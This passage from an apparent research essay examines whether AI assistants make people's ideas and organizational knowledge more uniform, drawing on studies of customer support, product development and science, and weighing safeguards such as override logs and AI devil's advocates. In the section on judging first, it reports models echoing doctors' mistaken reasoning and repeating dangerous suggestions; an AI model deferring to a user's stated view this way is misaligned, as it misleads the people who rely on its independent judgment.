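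These tests probably overstate how similar two users' answers would be, because every model got the same short request. An engineer who describes what she heard from a pump, how old it is and what she has already tried gives the assistant information that other users don't. If everyone types in the same error code, the tests are a better guide to how similar their answers will be.

Many of the findings also come from studies of older models. Hosanagar and Ahn used ChatGPT 3.5; Doshi and Hauser used versions of GPT-4, as did Liu, Zhou and colleagues; and Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o. By late 2026, companies had released much more capable systems. Greater capability doesn't guarantee more variety, since a model could produce an idea nobody had thought of and give it to everyone who asked. More capable models might also reduce variety by making people more willing to defer to them. *IDEAFix*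 (June 2026) still found that models from different providers converged on similar ideas. Prompts designed to make the models more creative produced some ideas that were more novel, but did not remove the overlap.

Other attempts to make a model's answers more varied have had mixed results. Developers can raise its temperature setting, which makes its choice of words more random, but Wenger and Kenett found that this soon produced nonsense. Users can tell the model to answer as different characters, or personas, as *Diverse AI Personas* recommends. But in one dataset analyzed in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), AI solutions produced with random personas were more alike than those produced without them (a similarity of 0.817, compared with 0.763), and both sets were more alike than people's own solutions (0.609).

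*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) found in a writing experiment that people who had help from one model expressed more similar ideas than people without AI, while those who had help from two models were about as varied as people without AI. This seems to conflict with the evidence that models are alike, but even small differences between two answers might prompt people to think about which they prefer and why. Having a choice is probably not enough by itself, since Doshi and Hauser's writers became more alike even when they could choose from five ideas by one model. The essays in the two-model experiment took a median of 11 minutes, so it doesn't show whether people would keep comparing answers once doing so became routine. An engineer with two assistants that usually agree might soon stop opening the second one.

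## What happens to variety in workplaces and in science

Experiments show that people's work becomes more alike while they use AI, but these experiments rarely follow a whole organization. March's model suggests examining how fast an organization's members adopt its code, and whether the code keeps changing in response to members who still disagree with it. Several studies of AI assistants in real workplaces, done mostly to measure productivity, provide some evidence about how fast people converge, but much less about whether anyone still learns from the people who differ.

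### An assistant trained on the best agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; published in an economics journal in 2025) studied the closest real counterpart to March's model, a customer-support operation whose AI assistant learned from its best agents. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat, in sessions of about 40 minutes. The assistant's developer started with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on past conversations labeled by outcome, giving extra weight to those of top performers. The assistant suggested replies and links to company documents, which agents were free to ignore.

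Like March's code, the assistant learns from the best performers and passes what it learns to everyone else. It also has blanks, as the code does. On topics with too little training data, it suggests nothing and agents use their own judgment.

The company introduced the assistant mainly in fall 2020 and the following winter. Training places were limited, so agents on the same team got access at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used 3 million chats by 5,172 agents to compare how performance changed for agents with and without access. Managers chose the order of access, so the rollout was not randomized, although a pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results.

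Agents with access to the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36 percent more, while the most skilled fifth did not change significantly. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

The agents' language also converged. The average cosine similarity between the text of high-skill and low-skill agents was 0.55 before the assistant arrived and 0.61 among agents with access to it. The similarity between a high-skill agent's own text from before and after the assistant arrived was 0.67. If that is the most similarity one could realistically expect, the assistant closed about half the gap. The low-skill agents' language changed more, so they probably moved toward the high-skill agents rather than the reverse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence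 suggestive, because customers may have started asking about different things.

What happened when the system crashed suggests that agents had changed more than their wording. During these outages, agents who had used the assistant for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before it arrived. This improvement grew with exposure and appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. They had apparently learned new ways of working. (Outages were rare, and the data show only how long these chats took, not whether the agent solved the problem.)

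The company also seems to have been losing its equivalent of slow learners. At first, agents with more than a year's experience followed 30 percent of the assistant's suggestions, while those with under three months followed 37 percent. Five months later, both groups were following more suggestions than before, and their rates had converged. Agents still rejected most of the suggestions.

Some of this convergence probably did the company little harm. Agents saved the most time on moderately rare problems, which they had seldom handled but the training data covered well enough. In simulations by Chanda and colleagues, deference did the least harm where people had few correct beliefs of their own to lose.

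The company also had plenty of newcomers. By industry estimates, 60 percent of contact-center agents leave each year, or about 7 percent a month. The assistant seems to have made new agents about 40 percent less likely to leave, but even if it did the same for everyone, turnover would still be nearly 4 percent a month. If a period in the model is a month, that is above the 3 percent level at which fast socialization became the better policy in Rodan's stable world. A company whose engineers stay for twenty years lacks the protection that newcomers provide.

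### Whether the assistant goes on learning

The most skilled agents solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems once they had the assistant, and customers were slightly less satisfied with them. Yet these agents increased their use of the assistant's suggestions as quickly as other agents did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some may have accepted an adequate reply to save the effort of writing a better one.

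This could affect everyone, because the developer uses top agents' conversations to keep training the assistant. At Allianz, the traders' varied choices gave the machine better data. If the best support agents send the replies the assistant suggests, its next version will be trained partly on the assistant's own output.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the assistant got worse over time. Agents who joined later, and so started with a more recent version, gained as much in their first month as those who had joined earlier. But this only shows that the assistant did not get noticeably worse within a few months. It might still have missed improvements that agents working more independently would have supplied.

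The assistant has an advantage over March's code because its training data include results. If a standard reply stops working, the conversations that contain it will start to go badly. Retraining can correct for that, but it can't reveal a better reply that no agent has tried.

Agents had little financial reason to try a new approach. Managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's pay, and these depended on the agent's own results, such as chats per hour or the share of problems solved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who had no data on individual pay, describe no reward for agents whose work the assistant learned from, and suggest that companies may need to create one. March's slow learners also got little in return for what others learned from them. According to one manager, some contact centers already ask skilled agents to review the assistant's suggestions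 and write better ones, which would help the code keep learning.

The study was too short to show what happens to knowledge in the long run, and the company's products and customers' questions were fairly stable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that an assistant could spread outdated practices where products and questions change faster. Results may also differ between companies. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved agents' interactions with customers but did not help solve more of the customers' problems, and that it disrupted the best agents' work.

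### Broader proposals that resemble each other

Unlike customer support, which mostly involves finding known answers, product development needs new ones. In a 2024 experiment described in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 791 employees of the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble spend a day working on real problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

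Among people working alone without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones. When people working alone used AI, this difference disappeared. Their proposals had the balance that normally takes a pair, and experts who did not know who had used AI rated them at least as highly as proposals from pairs without AI.

This is good evidence that AI can widen the range of ideas one person draws on. An engineer who used to think only about the seal might now consider how nurses use the pump. But the two departments also became more alike. If engineers and sales staff bring the same balanced proposal to a meeting, neither group has much to learn from the other.

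Dell'Acqua and colleagues report in an endnote that the AI-assisted solutions were more similar in meaning, as in the laboratory experiments. They also found that AI did not narrow the gap in quality between people's best and worst ideas. These findings are compatible because ideas about the same thing can still range from poor to excellent.

| How people worked | Average quality, in standard deviations above working alone without AI | Chance of a solution in the top tenth |
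|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

Pairs with AI were the only group significantly more likely than people working alone without AI to produce a top solution. Their lead over pairs without AI could be due to chance. Still, a firm needs a higher average with no loss of spread when only the best performer wins. The benefit would shrink if competitors' assistants gave them the same ideas.

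AI users were worse at recognizing their best ideas. Everyone listed five ideas and then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, while individuals and pairs with AI did so about 37 percent of the time (guessing would give 20 percent). The AI users still developed better ideas because their initial ideas were better. But an organization also has to recognize which ideas are right, so a lasting loss of judgment could eventually outweigh the benefit of better initial ideas.

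A one-day workshop can't show whether any such loss lasts, or what Procter & Gamble learned from the proposals. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final text. They may have deferred to the AI, or they may have questioned it closely until they liked what it wrote.

### Who asks whom

If people ask an assistant instead of a colleague, a colleague who disagrees with the manual has fewer chances to say so. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes an experiment with 316 employees at a European technology-services firm. The researchers randomly chose which of 42 teams received an assistant customized with the firm's own knowledge. After three months, however, employees with the assistant had more ties to colleagues than the control group did and exchanged knowledge with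 them more often.

Technical specialists gained more than sales staff as sources of knowledge, while sales staff gained most in the number of projects they carried out. Perhaps the assistant answered the easy questions and left people with harder ones that only a specialist could answer. The researchers themselves first proposed that the assistant makes collaboration easier by translating between employees. The revised paper, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, proposes instead that it frees up time for collaboration. Both versions also suggest that the assistant makes individuals more valuable as sources of knowledge.

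More contact between people gives an unusual belief more ways to spread without first being written into the manual. It can also make people agree too soon, as in Fang and colleagues' simulation. The INSEAD experiment measured who exchanged knowledge with whom, so it can't show whether specialists changed their colleagues' minds or repeated what the assistant had already told them.

A larger experiment suggests that such changes in contact may not be typical. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues followed 6,000 workers in several industries for six months. Half of the workers had AI in their e-mail, document and meeting software. Those who used it spent three fewer hours a week on e-mail, a drop of 25 percent. But AI mainly affected habits that people could change on their own, and had less effect on those that required coordination. The results may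 differ from those at the INSEAD firm because that firm's assistant contained knowledge about the firm. Workers may also have spent less time on e-mail without sending fewer messages, so the result doesn't show that colleagues were telling each other less.

### A healthcare system with more ideas than it can use

Batia Wiesenfeld and Katherine Kellogg looked more directly at how an organization changes what it knows. *Generative organizational learning* (2025), their case study of a healthcare system that adopted generative AI early, describes how people there searched for ideas, created solutions, passed on knowledge and discarded what didn't work. They argue that useful knowledge had become abundant in this organization, whereas research on organizational learning usually assumes it is scarce.

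According to NYU Stern's *Why Most Organizations Aren't Getting Value from Generative AI*, a summary of the study, AI let employees far outside the usual expert roles search for solutions and propose their own. In March's terms, more members could contribute to the code. To channel these contributions, leaders can hold "promptathons", where staff try out AI on problems together, and office hours where anyone can get help. *The First Generative AI Prompt-A-Thon in Healthcare* (Small, Malhotra and colleagues, 2024) describes one such event, where teams worked with real healthcare data and received cards suggesting tasks that AI could perform.

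The hard part is then deciding which ideas to adopt, because some are inaccurate or unsafe, and a larger supply doesn't help if the filtering is poor. One safeguard in the study is a "judge", a language model that evaluates and filters what other models produce, and so has some influence over what gets into the code. A judge that shares the assistant's errors would probably let them through, and it might reject a nurse's correct observation for contradicting the usual advice.

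Wiesenfeld and Kellogg studied one healthcare system, an unusually advanced organization. Their case shows how AI can bring more people into organizational learning, but without a comparison organization, it can't show that the healthcare system ended up knowing more. An organization could also discard many outdated practices and still lose a few good ones that only a minority defended.

### Scientists who use AI

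Science offers a much longer record, because scientists publish their results. The published literature is a loose equivalent of March's code, since scientists learn from it and add to it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) is the analysis of 41.3 million papers mentioned earlier. It covers six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, about 311,000 papers that used AI.

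Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it began leading research projects 1.37 years sooner. These differences may arise because ambitious or well-funded scientists are more likely to adopt AI. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

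To measure the range of topics, the researchers converted papers into vectors and calculated how widely equal-sized batches were spread. Papers that used AI covered a range 4.63 percent smaller than other papers did. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. The best explanation they found was that AI is most useful where there are plenty of data to analyze, so research concentrates in those areas. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are scarce, may get less attention.

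This is weaker evidence of narrowing than it first appears, because it compares AI papers with other papers, not science with AI to science without it. Papers that share any method might cover less ground than other papers because the method suits certain problems. AI papers were also only 0.75 percent of the total, though their share has grown quickly. Science as a whole becomes narrower only if scientists leave other topics to write AI papers.

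The evidence on how scientists respond to one another is closer to March's concern about whether the code keeps learning. Hao and colleagues found that papers citing the same earlier work cited each other 22 percent less often when that earlier work used AI. Many researchers were building on the same well-known paper without responding to one another, and some were doing nearly the same work. The members in March's model don't respond to one another either, but the code at least learns from the best of them.

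Teams that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, 31 percent fewer than the 2.89 on teams that didn't. If AI is replacing junior scientists rather than just being popular in small teams, science may be losing some of the independent beliefs that newcomers bring.

Most of these papers used older kinds of machine learning to analyze data. A biologist who uses a neural network to classify cells isn't deferring to an assistant, so Hao and colleagues' study is better evidence about which problems AI draws people to than about what happens when they accept an assistant's answers. They found a similar pattern in the latest papers, from the era of language models, but call that result preliminary. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) connects the narrower topics to March's article. It suggests that AI may make it easier to search close to existing knowledge while limiting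 more distant search, but describes the overall effect on scientific creativity as uncertain.

### Papers since ChatGPT

A study of more than 400,000 papers offers more direct evidence about AI assistants. According to the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (2026), it found that since ChatGPT's release, authors have published more papers each, and the papers have become more alike in content and style. We would expect this if AI were reducing variety, but a before-and-after comparison also picks up everything else that changed, including new subjects that many scientists took up at once.

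The trend is also hard to measure, because as the literature grows, any given paragraph is more likely to resemble something already published, even if scientists are as original as ever. *More of the same?* (2026) avoided this problem by comparing each paper with a fixed number of earlier ones. In more than 26,000 papers from 2015 to 2025, it still found a growing share with passages that resemble recent work, and the papers they cited explained almost none of the growth. AI is one possible cause, but others predate ChatGPT. Electronic access, for example, had already concentrated attention on a smaller set of established papers.

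*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) shows how easily someone could blame AI too soon. It counted the four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper across 44 years of CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers.

| Conference year | Share of four-word phrases found in at least two papers |
|---|---|
| 2009 to 2020, average | 0.39% |
| 2021 | 0.42% |
| 2022 | 0.44% |
| 2023 | 0.43% |
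| 2024 | 0.43% |
| 2025 | 0.45% |
| 2026 | 0.39% |

The writing was more formulaic in 2025 than in 2020, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the change to AI. The rise began three conferences before authors could have used the new tools, and it disappeared in 2026, when more of them were probably using AI than ever. The count also covers only phrases, so it doesn't show whether the authors' ideas became more alike.

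Some evidence points toward more variety. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that scientists who began using language models to draft papers then produced 24 to 89 percent more of them, depending on field and background. They also cited a wider range of earlier work, including more books and newer and less-cited publications. Overlooked findings have a better chance of influencing others if AI assistants bring them to scientists' attention.

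Scientists can read more widely while their papers grow more similar, much as Procter & Gamble's employees drew on more kinds of expertise while their proposals grew more alike. For example, two scientists may each find ten obscure papers and use them to support the same argument. Or AI may add references that the scientists hardly read.

The same study found that complex writing went with better papers before language models, but with weaker ones among papers written with AI. Reviewers who still treat complex writing as a sign of quality will make more mistakes, and they have more papers to judge. Readers of the literature could then learn less from the scientists who are right, even if scientists disagree with each other as much as ever.

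### A study that could measure long-run knowledge

None of these studies measures long-run knowledge. To measure it, researchers would need to repeatedly ask questions whose answers eventually become known.

The medical-device company could do this at its service depots. Researchers would randomly assign some depots to work without an assistant, some to use one that only head office updates, and some to use one that also takes in engineers' corrections. They would have to assign whole depots because variety is a property of a group, and because engineers with the assistant would soon share its answers with colleagues at the same depot who didn't have it.

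Every few months, each engineer would answer the same questions privately and without AI, such as which part causes a certain fault in a certain kind of hospital. The researchers would put the same questions to the manual and the assistant. A laboratory would later take apart a random sample of failed pumps to find out who had been right. (If it found a danger to patients, the company would have to tell every depot at once and drop that question from the comparison.)

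The answers would show how fast engineers came to agree and whether what they agreed on was true. To find out whether the code was still learning, the researchers would identify beliefs that only a few engineers held at the start but that later proved right, then record how many reached the manual or the assistant and how long that took. An organization that loses most of these beliefs is in the position March described, even if its repairs are getting faster.

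Such a study would need about 16 depots per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in final knowledge. That is roughly how far organizations made up mostly of slow learners finished ahead of those made up mostly of fast learners in Chanda and colleagues' simulations. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 63 depots per group. Both figures assume that final knowledge among depots with the same arrangement has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

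The length of the study is a bigger obstacle. It would have to run until engineers' beliefs stopped changing, and preferably through the introduction of a new pump, to show how well each group noticed that the old answers no longer applied. That could take several years, and the assistant's developer would probably replace the underlying model more than once in that time. The company couldn't isolate the effect of any one model, but it could learn whether engineers end up knowing more at depots that feed their corrections back into the assistant than at depots that don't.

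## Ways to protect independent and dissenting judgment

A company that already uses an assistant can't wait several years for such a study, but it can adopt safeguards in the meantime. March's model helps sort them by what they change: how fast people drop their own beliefs (p1), how readily the code takes up better ones (p2), how many newcomers arrive with independent beliefs (p3), or how much the answers that people learn from vary. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards, but they mostly measured decision quality and rarely whether an organization learned from the people who disagreed.

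### Judging first, then asking the assistant

An engineer could write down "worn seal" before she sees the assistant's answer. Her recorded judgment would still count even if p1 is high and she soon drops the belief. In the earlier example, where four engineers blame the seal and one blames the sensor, the manual usually had only one chance of being corrected when the engineers learned fast, with a probability of 27 percent. If the manual's editors count the recorded judgments instead, the majority for the seal remains, and the chance of a correction within five periods is 79 percent.

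Advice columns already recommend writing down ideas first. Dunham (2026), in *AI is making everyone's ideas the same. Here's how to stay creative*, quotes a speaker who guarantees that people who do this will have better ideas nine times out of ten, but the results of the trials are less encouraging.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. One group answered with ordinary resources, then saw an AI system's analysis and could revise. Their score rose from 75 to 82 percent. The other group saw the AI's analysis first and scored 85 percent. The three-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps, by 8.9 points. Judging first also took about a minute longer per case. The trial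 therefore gives no evidence that judging first improves decisions, so the argument for it has to rest on the record it leaves of what people thought before they saw the AI's analysis.

Time pressure makes this drawback larger. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people read conflicting documents and wrote a reasoned decision. The table shows their average essay scores.

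| When people had the AI | With 10 minutes | With 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes to work, those who had to start alone and got the AI late did worst. With 30 minutes, those who started alone tended to do better, although no two groups differed significantly. In the longer session, people who got the AI late also gave a more balanced set of arguments than people who never had it.

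The safeguard can fail because of the person or the machine. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* looked at 206 cases in which someone's first answer differed from the AI's. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people adopted the AI's answer 82 percent of the time when they had started with the lowest confidence and 36 percent when they had started with the highest. The pattern remained after the analysis allowed for who was right, so confidence protected wrong answers too. (Only 27 people took part.)

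An AI assistant can echo a person's judgment if it reads it before answering. When the doctors in Everett and colleagues' study went first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of a sample of cases, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 model configurations on 61 published cases. When the prompt included a doctor's reasoning that missed the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. A company can avoid most of this echoing by storing the engineer's judgment where the assistant can't read it until it has produced its own answer.

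### Leaving some people without the assistant

A company can also create slow learners on purpose by giving the assistant to most engineers but not all. p1 is then lower for the few who work without it and stays high for everyone else, and this kind of mixture did well in March's simulation.

The accuracy lost by having some engineers work without the assistant is easy to estimate. Suppose engineers are right 70 percent of the time alone and 80 percent with the assistant. If one in ten works without it, the company's overall accuracy falls from 80 to 79 percent. Now suppose the assistant always misdiagnoses a fault that accounts for 3 percent of repairs. If the engineers without it find the right answer and everyone adopts it, accuracy rises by about 2.7 points, so each year the correction stays useful makes up for nearly three years of the 1-point loss. If the assistant makes no such systematic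 mistakes, the company loses that point without gaining anything in return.

Giving teams an AI assistant only after they had searched for ideas themselves added little to creativity in the best trial so far. In *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 148 teams of three students designed a product in 40 minutes, with 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop them, and 10 to review. Some teams had an AI assistant only during the search, some only during selection and development, and some had none. Experts rated the early-access teams' proposals 0.83 standard deviations more creative than those of teams without AI. The gain from late access was about a quarter as large and could have been due to chance.

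The late-access teams kept few of their own ideas once they could use the assistant. They had about four ideas at that point, as many as teams without AI, but only 11 percent of those ideas reached the final submission, compared with 32 percent among teams without AI. They also used 29 percent of their requests to generate new options, though they had been told to choose among the ones they had. Delaying access preserves very little if people then learn quickly from the assistant, so a company that wants independent ideas has to collect them before people start using it.

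Early access also had a drawback, because teams that had it wrote down only 1.3 ideas of their own on average, compared with 3.9 for teams without AI. They chose from a pool of about 20 ideas, nearly all from the assistant. Huang and colleagues measured the quality of each team's proposals, so the trial can't show whether other teams would have learned more if these teams had come up with more ideas themselves.

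A standing warning against overreliance is a milder measure and had a more modest effect. When some early-access teams saw one, the share of their text that closely matched the assistant's fell from 65 to 47 percent, without a significant change in quality. A warning takes almost no effort to add, but people may stop noticing it after a month.

Engineers without the official assistant may use one on their phones or ask a nearby colleague who has it. Putting the two groups in separate depots would reduce this, but in Fang and colleagues' simulation, groups with almost no outside contact learned the least.

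### Hiring and moving people for difference

Turnover (p3) helps only if newcomers' beliefs are independent of the organization's code. If an AI system ranks applicants by how closely they resemble existing staff, p3 stays the same but loses much of its benefit.

This would be hard to notice. Suppose the manual's answers are correct for 24 of 30 yes-or-no questions, and applicants answer at random. The company hires either a random applicant or the one whose answers best match the manual's.

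| Who gets the job | Right answers out of 30 | Right answers on the 6 questions the manual gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A random applicant | 15.0 | 3.0 |
| The closest match among 10 | 17.5 | 2.2 |
| The closest match among 100 | 19.1 | 1.6 |

A recruit chosen from 100 applicants knows more than an unscreened one, so every check on the quality of hiring would favor screening, but the screened recruit brings only about half as many corrections. Some screening may still be worthwhile, because March's code learns only from members who are more accurate overall than the code, and a recruit who starts at 19 reaches that point sooner than one who starts at 15.

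The evidence here is thin. *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI for Organizational Selection and Socialization* offers what it calls informed guesses. It distinguishes recruits who are committed to an organization's values from those who only act as if they are, and predicts that people will adapt strategically to whatever system a company adopts. Applicants who use AI to write what the screening system prefers would make the two groups harder to tell apart, since even the applications of people who think differently would look the same.

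Moving existing staff between departments is a cheaper way to get some of the benefit of a newcomer. A designer who joins the pump repair team for six months brings beliefs that she didn't get from the service manual. She will also be slow and make beginner's mistakes. The benefit shrinks if both departments have been consulting the same assistant.

### An AI devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against whatever a group is about to agree on. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people do this badly when they don't believe the argument. It can also strain their relations with colleagues, a risk an AI system doesn't face. In March's terms, an AI devil's advocate might lower p1 by making people hesitate before they conform. More of those who privately disagree might then count toward the majority that changes the code.

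Groups decided better with an AI facilitator in the most favorable trial, reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates by text chat, and each person had some information that the others lacked. Two-thirds of the groups had an AI system that could summarize the discussion, prompt a quiet member or raise an alternative when agreement came too quickly. The AI had no information about which candidate was best. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5 percent of the groups with AI, compared with 32.6 percent of those without it.

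The trial can't show how much of this improvement came from the devil's advocate, because nearly everyone in the groups with AI also saw a summary, and some were prompted to speak up. These groups argued more, but they also sent about 60 percent more messages of agreement and were much more likely to vote unanimously. Since a group counted as correct only if all three members were right, some of the improvement may have come from better coordination at the end.

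A larger experiment found no such improvement. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked 281 groups of five to choose a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator, which did not play devil's advocate, got groups to mention about three more of the 30 available facts. Of the groups with the AI, 23 percent chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of groups without any help, but this difference could be due to chance. If the groups with the AI had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63 percent would have chosen correctly.

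The two tasks differed in whether any member was likely to start out favoring the right answer, which would matter in March's model. Córdova and colleagues gave each member information that favored a different candidate, so one of the three should have started out leaning toward the right one. Alsobay and colleagues gave all five members information that favored the same wrong city. An AI facilitator may be able to help a group recognize a correct minority view but not supply one that nobody holds. The experiments also used different AI models and group sizes, so this explanation needs a direct test.

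Neither experiment gave any participant power over another. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) grouped one "junior" with three "seniors" who believed they controlled part of the junior's pay. The group chose what the seniors preferred about 80 percent of the time. AI counterarguments made juniors more satisfied with the result. In another version, juniors could send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors then felt less safe disagreeing than they did with no AI (3.17 versus 4.25 on a seven-point scale). They had watched the seniors dismiss their opinions when the AI posted them, and one senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

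*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with 48 people, which also found that AI counterarguments raised satisfaction without significantly changing how safe people felt. That is a little worrying, because a group could hear an AI's objection, ignore it and feel better about its decision without becoming any more likely to listen to an engineer who disagrees.

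### Asking the model for variety

Prompting or training a model to give varied answers changes what people learn from it without changing p1 or p2. Two engineers who both defer to the model may therefore still end up with different beliefs.

AI's ideas could be much more varied, at least those from older models. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* compared ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 with people's ideas in five datasets and found the AI's less varied every time, by 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. Better prompts can help. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* cites Meincke and colleagues, who got the most variety by having the model reason through several steps before answering, and Bordas and colleagues, who did best by introducing unrelated knowledge. The style of interaction also matters. In *Partnering with Generative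 AI*, an assistant that made suggestions narrowed people's ideas for using everyday objects but not for new products.

Developers can go further by changing how models are trained. The usual method rewards a model for good answers, which encourages it to repeat the same good one. *Science and Technology Daily* describes a method called DARLING, proposed in 2025, that rewards both quality and diversity. It also reports that researchers at Meta and MIT had a model identify the type of task before choosing how to vary its answers. For an algebra problem, the model would vary how it reached the solution but keep the solution correct. Most companies rent their models and can't retrain them, so they would depend on vendors to change the training.

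If everyone sees the same ten ideas and picks the most appealing, they will converge, however varied those ideas are. *Diverse AI Personas* therefore varied the ideas that different people received. But varied answers can still be wrong. In Fazelpour and colleagues' simulation, random advice helped little when a solution had to fit the rest of a team's work.

### Recording overrides

Whenever an engineer rejects the assistant's diagnosis, the company could record both diagnoses, her reason for disagreeing, and what happened to the pump. This raises p2, the rate at which the manual learns from the staff, because the manual can then change without anyone having to win an argument. It is the only safeguard here that directly helps when an assistant has replaced the manual and otherwise hardly learns from the staff.

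An override log can be useful with only a few entries. Suppose engineers who override the assistant are right 30 percent of the time overall. If the log shows ten overrides in favor of the seal for one fault, and eight were right, the chance of a result at least that good by luck is about 1 in 600. The manual probably needs changing, but a company that tracks a thousand kinds of fault should expect one or two such patterns by luck, so it should check each one on new repairs before changing the manual.

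Evidence from workplaces is indirect. Retraining the Allianz system on the traders' choices changed its advice, but the traders were not explaining their disagreements. *Knowledge Activation* reports that Yahoo built 87 packages of company knowledge for its AI agents, and that 67 surveyed engineers estimated these saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. The survey measured the engineers' experience and doesn't show whether their corrections improved the packages.

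*Knowledge Activation* also cites a finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that adding files of background instructions made coding agents complete fewer tasks and raised costs by more than 20 percent. A company that pastes every engineer's objection into the assistant's instructions could therefore make the assistant worse. It could also spread mistakes. In Lopez and colleagues' tests, models at least occasionally repeated 32 percent of the mistaken suggestions that doctors had judged potentially fatal. An override should reach the assistant only after someone has checked the outcome.

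The log takes time, and people may fill it in carelessly. One possible format comes from *Think Before You Accept* (2026), which required students to accept or reject each of eight AI suggestions separately and write a brief reason. An engineer with twelve repairs a day might soon write "seal" as the reason every time. If managers use the log to find out who disobeys the assistant, engineers will stop overriding it, and the log will no longer record any disagreement.

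### Paying for what dissent is worth to others

Most of these safeguards require some people to perform worse now so that others can benefit later. March's slow learners got little of the benefit they produced, and in Zhong and colleagues' model, people abandon any way of using AI that makes them less skilled than their neighbors. A company that relies on volunteers will therefore get too few. Even in Everett and colleagues' one-hour trial, six of the 43 doctors who had to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's departed from the procedure in at least one case, while all 27 in the AI-first group followed theirs throughout.

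The size of the gap depends on how many other people could use the correction. Suppose a fault has two possible causes. The assistant names the sensor, and the engineer thinks there is a probability q that it is the seal. If she counts only her own successful repairs, she should try the seal only when q is above one half. Now suppose that a success would lead to a correction that saves N later repairs, while following the assistant would teach the company nothing. Trying the seal is then better for the company whenever

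q > 1 / (N + 2)

If N is 8, the threshold is 10 percent. Whenever she thinks there is a 10 to 50 percent chance that the seal is the cause, the company would like her to try it, but she has a reason not to because of her own record. A bonus worth eight successful repairs, paid when the correction proves right, would remove the conflict.

The bonus is harder to get right than the formula suggests. It may take two years to find out whether a seal lasts, and the engineer may have left by then. The company can't credit her for a correction it never checks. A bonus for every objection, right or wrong, would attract guesses, probably many of them. Huang and colleagues' results show how much a verdict can depend on what an organization counts. Late-access teams submitted 73 percent more proposals than teams without AI, and a credit of just 0.1 points per proposal was enough to make their adjusted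 score significantly better.

Some safeguards avoid the problem because nobody has to volunteer. Software can hide the assistant's answer until the engineer has entered hers. A company can choose depots by lot to work without the assistant, rotate them so that nobody's career suffers, and judge their engineers against each other instead of against colleagues who have it. Requiring independent work can't make people think hard, though, because an engineer who must enter an answer before seeing the assistant's can type anything.

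### When the dissenter is usually wrong

There is a good case against adopting most of these measures. Suppose an assistant answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95 percent of the time, a competent engineer does so 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 23 percent of cases, and the engineer will be right in only about one in six of those, because most of the disagreements come from her more frequent errors.

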